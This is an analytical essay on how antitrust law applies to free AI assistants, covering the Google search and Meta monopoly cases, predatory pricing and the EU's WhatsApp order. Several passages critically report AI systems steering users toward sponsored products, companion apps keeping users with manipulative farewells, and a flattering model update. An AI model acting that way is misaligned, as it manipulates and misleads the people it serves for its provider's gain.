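Nobody has a good unit for attention. Newman imagines measuring it in "attens", but admits that users can't look up how many a service takes. Twelve short, skippable ads may bother people less than one long ad they can't skip. An assistant's user might hardly notice a labelled box below an answer but lose a lot of money by following a biased recommendation. Measuring attention in seconds would make the box look more harmful than the recommendation.

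Some ads also benefit the people who see them. Viewers watched the ten most popular ads on YouTube in 2014 425 million times, many of them presumably by choice. If someone looking for hiking boots sees an ad for a good pair at half price, the ad may be worth more to them than the attention it takes. So more advertising is not always equivalent to a higher price.

The last objection is that free services leave users much better off. Newman quotes Manne and Wright, two defenders of the technology companies, who joked in 2010 that internet monopolists were "really pathetic at extracting profits" because they gave most of their products away. The study of Facebook by Brynjolfsson and colleagues supports part of this argument, since the median user valued access at about $32 a month. But that is the value of having Facebook at all, while an antitrust case depends on whether users would get a better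 service with more competition. If an assistant is worth $30 a month to a user but would be worth $33 with stronger rivals, the user still gains from having it but loses $3 a month from the lack of competition.

A company might also argue that restrictions on one group pay for a free service to another. American Express made a similar argument for its rules that barred merchants from encouraging customers to use other cards, saying the rules helped pay for cardholders' rewards. A trial court rejected this defence in 2015, and Newman approved. But in 2018 the Supreme Court ruled for American Express and said courts must consider both sides of a card network together.

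The Supreme Court focused on platforms that carry out a transaction between two groups, and distinguished them from newspapers that sell advertising. An assistant that shows ads below its answers is more like a newspaper, while an agent that completes purchases is more like a card network. If courts follow this distinction, a company whose agent charges merchants commissions could be harder to sue successfully than one that only sells ads.

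### Google's advertisers paid the higher price

United States v. Google avoided some of these difficulties because Google's advertisers pay with money. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington held that Google had unlawfully monopolised general search and the text ads that appear with it through exclusive contracts with browser developers, phone makers and mobile networks (Congressional Research Service, *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search*, 2024).

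Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had raised the price of text ads substantially above the competitive level, according to passages of his ruling reproduced in *United States & Co-Plaintiff States v. Google LLC*, a set of trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice. The ads had also become worse for advertisers, because Google gave them less information about the searches that triggered their ads and no longer let them opt out of having their ads matched to searches they had not chosen.

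Users paid nothing, so for them Mehta looked at quality. Google had concluded in a 2020 study that it would not lose search revenue if it made its search results significantly worse. Mehta treated the ability to lower quality without fear of losing users much like the ability to raise a price. The study did not prove that Google had made search worse, and Google had improved it over the years.

Few outsiders could have produced such a study. If an AI company tested a cheaper model on its free users and found that hardly anyone left, a court could use the results in the same way. But the users might have stayed because they couldn't tell the difference, in which case more competition wouldn't necessarily help them.

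By the time Mehta decided on remedies in September 2025, AI assistants had become the most promising challengers to Google. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive contracts for distributing its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. The ban was meant to stop Google from doing with Gemini what it had done with search. He also ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors, which could include AI companies.

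Google may still pay companies such as Apple to feature its products, though Mehta later limited contracts that make those products the default to one year. He reasoned partly that AI companies had more money and better technology than most of Google's earlier challengers. That makes it more likely that someone can outbid Google for a place on a phone, but it does little to help a new company that can't afford to bid. The winner also still has to recover the payment from its users, advertisers or investors.

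Both sides have appealed. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling. The government wants it to uphold the ruling but stop Google from sharing its search ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). In Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, the states that joined the case argue that Google could otherwise use the profits from its past violations to buy the next generation of defaults.

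The DOJ and Google have asked for a hearing in the search appeal as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the remedies.

### Why the case against Meta failed

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had a harder case against Meta because it claimed that the users themselves were getting a worse deal. The agency said Meta had kept a monopoly in "personal social networking" by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It defined this market to include only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and a small app called MeWe. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Meta had no monopoly.

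The court adapted the market test by replacing the price with a "quality-adjusted price", which rises when a free app gets worse. It asked whether a company that controlled Facebook and Instagram would make the most money by making them about 5% worse than they would be under competition. Nobody could observe the answer directly, so the court looked at what people did when an experiment paid them to use Meta's apps less, when Meta or YouTube had outages, and when India banned TikTok.

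This evidence persuaded the court that people treated TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram. With both included in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly. The FTC also had to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, even though its complaint was about acquisitions made more than a decade earlier. By 2025, posts from friends accounted for only 17% of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7% of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent much more of that time watching videos, as they did on TikTok.

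The FTC also tried to prove Meta's power directly. The table lists its main arguments and the evidence or reasoning the court found more convincing.

| FTC's argument | Why the court rejected it |
| --- | --- |
| Meta made its apps worse by adding ads | The ads had become more relevant and the apps had gained features |
| Users' opinions of the apps had fallen | The surveys mostly measured Meta's reputation, which followed the news |
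| Meta neglected posts from friends | Showing people 20% more or fewer of these posts hardly changed their time on Facebook |
| Meta showed more ads to people less likely to leave | Companies in competitive markets also charge customers different prices |
| Meta's profits were unusually high | Good technology or successful investments could explain them |

The court accepted that people dislike ads, but thought the dislike was slight. In one experiment, people who saw no ads spent just 7% more time on Facebook. Meta also estimated that cutting teenagers' ads by 80% would make them use Facebook only 3% more often. These figures are good measures of how much ads reduce use but weaker measures of annoyance, because someone whose friends are all on Facebook may put up with a lot before leaving.

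The court also noted that fewer than 0.01% of Meta's European users had paid for a version without ads, which cost €5.99 a month on the web. It contrasted this with the higher prices Netflix and Disney+ charge for plans without ads. But Netflix customers pay even for the plan with ads, while Facebook's version with ads was free, which added to its appeal. So the low number of subscribers doesn't show that ads do the other users almost no harm.

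Another part of the court's reasoning would be risky to apply to AI. People had become more likely to buy something after seeing one of Meta's ads, and the court took this as a sign that the ads suited them better. That explanation is plausible for ordinary ads, but the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment led far more people to choose sponsored books, even though those books were no better on average. A court that looked only at those choices could have concluded that the recommendations had improved.

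The court also relied heavily on time spent. Instagram users who had Reels, Meta's short videos, spent 48% more time on the app than users who didn't, and the court treated this as evidence that people wanted Reels. People often spend more time on things they value, but manipulative farewell messages from companion apps also kept people talking, for reasons other than enjoyment.

The FTC also argued that relying on evidence that people switched to TikTok commits what lawyers call the "cellophane fallacy". A monopolist raises its price until it would lose too many customers by going any higher. At that point customers are close to leaving, so even poor substitutes look like strong competitors. Newman explains that the same can happen when a free service has already increased its advertising or data collection as far as users will tolerate. The FTC lost its case despite this argument.

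The court left open the possibility that Meta's apps had improved but were still worse than they would have been with more competition. It said this would be hard to prove directly, and that the FTC first had to show that Meta was a monopoly. That is a serious obstacle for any case about free AI, because models have been improving quickly. An assistant could become more capable every few months while its provider added ads and collected more data, and a court comparing it with last year's version would see an improvement.

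The FTC has appealed. Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce have urged the appeals court not to revive the case, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

For now, a lawyer bringing a case about free assistants should collect evidence of what people do when they can't use one. If ChatGPT is down for three hours and most of its users open Gemini or Claude, those assistants are close substitutes. If they use a search engine or wait, the market may need different boundaries. Since all these options have free versions, the zero-price effect would not distort the comparison.

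### Is a free assistant predatory?

A large company could also use a free assistant to drive out competitors that can't afford to lose as much money. Under US law, this is predatory pricing if the company charges less than some measure of its own cost and is likely to recoup the loss through monopoly profits.

Newman would count what a company earns from users' attention and data as part of the price, so a price of zero isn't necessarily below cost. A free radio station with plenty of advertisers, for example, is not selling below cost. OpenAI doesn't publish the cost of serving a free ChatGPT user, but ads brought in eight cents a month per user in August, which wouldn't pay for much computing, so its free plan could well meet this part of the test.

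Below-cost pricing would have been harder to prove in the 1990s, when Microsoft gave away its Internet Explorer browser. The browser cost more than $100 million a year to develop, but another copy cost almost nothing, so a price of zero was close to the cost of supplying one more user. An AI company pays for computing every time someone asks a question.

The requirement to recoup the loss would be much harder to meet. Suppose a company normally charges $5 a month for a plan that costs it $2 a month to provide. It gives the plan to 100 people for a year, at a cost of $2,400, and ten of them then stay and pay. The company makes a profit of $30 a month from those ten, so it needs 80 months to recover its money.

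To recover the loss in two years, the company would have to charge those users $12 a month. If competitors still offered a similar plan for $5, most of them would leave. The higher price works only if the competitors have gone and new ones can't easily replace them. Today a company that raised its price would face Google, Anthropic, Meta and many others, as well as models that anyone can download.

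Free plans and long giveaways, including the free year of ChatGPT Go in India, therefore look more like expensive promotions than predatory pricing under the American test. Hoping to sell subscriptions or ads later isn't enough to make a giveaway predatory. A new newspaper might give away copies for a month for the same reason, and readers benefit even if it later charges an ordinary price. Indian law would apply to the Indian offer, and its definition of predatory pricing focuses on below-cost prices meant to reduce competition or eliminate competitors.

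An AI company could also recoup the loss without ever charging users. Newman describes a company that starts with few ads, waits for its competitors to fail and then adds more ads than users would accept if they had a choice. ChatGPT had no ads for more than three years and now carries them, which fits the order of events in the theory. But the most important part of the theory is that competitors fail, and ChatGPT's main competitors are still in business.

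The most plausible case might involve a company that already dominates another market. Microsoft could afford to give away its browser because this helped protect its Windows profits. Google could lose money on a free assistant for years if that kept people from moving their searches, and the advertising that goes with them, to ChatGPT. A court that looked only for profits from the assistant would miss this benefit. But Google also has an ordinary reason to offer a free assistant, since its competitors do, and a plaintiff would have to separate the two motives.

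Plaintiffs have rarely won predatory pricing cases of any kind. Newman cites research finding that no plaintiff, including the Justice Department, had met both requirements since a 1986 Supreme Court decision. Courts are cautious partly because a mistaken ruling could stop companies from offering low prices. With free AI, such a ruling could take a useful service away from people who can't pay for it.

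### Meta AI inside WhatsApp

European authorities are focusing on how companies distribute their assistants. In July 2025 Italy's competition authority opened a case against Meta for installing its assistant, Meta AI, in WhatsApp, which the authority alleges is dominant among consumer messaging apps. Meta then changed its terms to stop other companies from offering their assistants on WhatsApp. In response, the authority widened the case and imposed temporary measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

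The European Commission began its own investigation and told Meta in February 2026 that, in its preliminary view, the ban broke EU competition law. Meta offered to let its competitors back in for a fee, but the Commission provisionally concluded that charging the fee was in effect the same as banning them. In June, the European Commission (2026) ordered Meta to restore their access while the investigation continues.

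Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, said competitors could not sustain the fee (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Her claim is plausible for free assistants. If an assistant earned as little from ads per user as ChatGPT did in August, a fee of one cent per message would use up a user's monthly ad income after eight messages. Competitors can't undercut Meta AI on price because it is already free, so being easy to reach matters more than it would if assistants charged users.

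Meta says the Commission is letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid business product for free while many European companies pay for it. This is a reasonable complaint about fairness between customers. But a bakery that answers questions about its cakes on WhatsApp isn't competing with Meta AI, so Meta has no reason to set the bakery's fee high enough to drive it away.

The full decision also rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation, whichever comes first, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal.

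The Commission still has to prove its case. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* says the decisive questions will be whether WhatsApp is indispensable to competing assistants and whether losing it would eliminate effective competition. ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users through its own app and website, which is a good argument for Meta. A smaller, lesser-known company might need WhatsApp much more. The law firm also points out that when the Commission imposed temporary measures on IMS Health in 2001, a court suspended them within months.

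The Commission acted early because it thinks regulators moved too slowly in earlier technology markets. It has also set out measures that Google must take under the Digital Markets Act. *Reaching tipping point*, by the law firm Hausfeld, links these measures to the same worry about AI assistants. Such rules have an advantage over an ordinary antitrust case because the Commission can act without first defining a market for free assistants.

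Opening WhatsApp would give people a wider choice of assistants, but it wouldn't change what any of those assistants does with their conversations.

### When users can't see what got worse

Competition disciplines a company only when users notice a problem and leave. If an assistant starts showing three ads under each answer instead of one, its users notice the same day, and a competitor can win them over by promising fewer. Antitrust law can help by making sure the competitor exists and people can reach it.

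Now suppose the assistant still shows one ad but starts recommending products that pay a commission. Its answers look much the same, and most users may not notice the bias, as in the book experiment. An honest competitor would gain few users and earn less from each, so it might be under pressure to copy the dishonest one. The same problem applies to data terms, which many users don't know.

Competition can make an assistant worse if users like the change, as they did in trials of the flattering GPT-4o update. More competitors would increase the pressure to build a model people enjoy, whether or not its advice is good for them.

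Newman observes that attention and information have no equivalent of a price tag. Regulators could create a rough one by requiring every provider to publish how many ads it shows per hundred answers, what share of its recommendations earn it money, and whether it trains on conversations by default. A provider with better numbers could then advertise them.
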